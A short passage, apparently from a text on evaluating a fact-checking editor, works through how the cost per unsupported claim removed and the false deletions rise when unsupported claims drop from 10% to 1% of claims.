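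An evaluation should also compare the cost per text with the number of errors removed. With 20 claims per text, the checker in the worked example removes an average of 1.2 unsupported claims per text when 10% of claims are unsupported. When only 1% are unsupported, it removes about one for every eight texts. Each unsupported claim removed then costs ten times as much, and the editor deletes about eight supported claims for every unsupported one.
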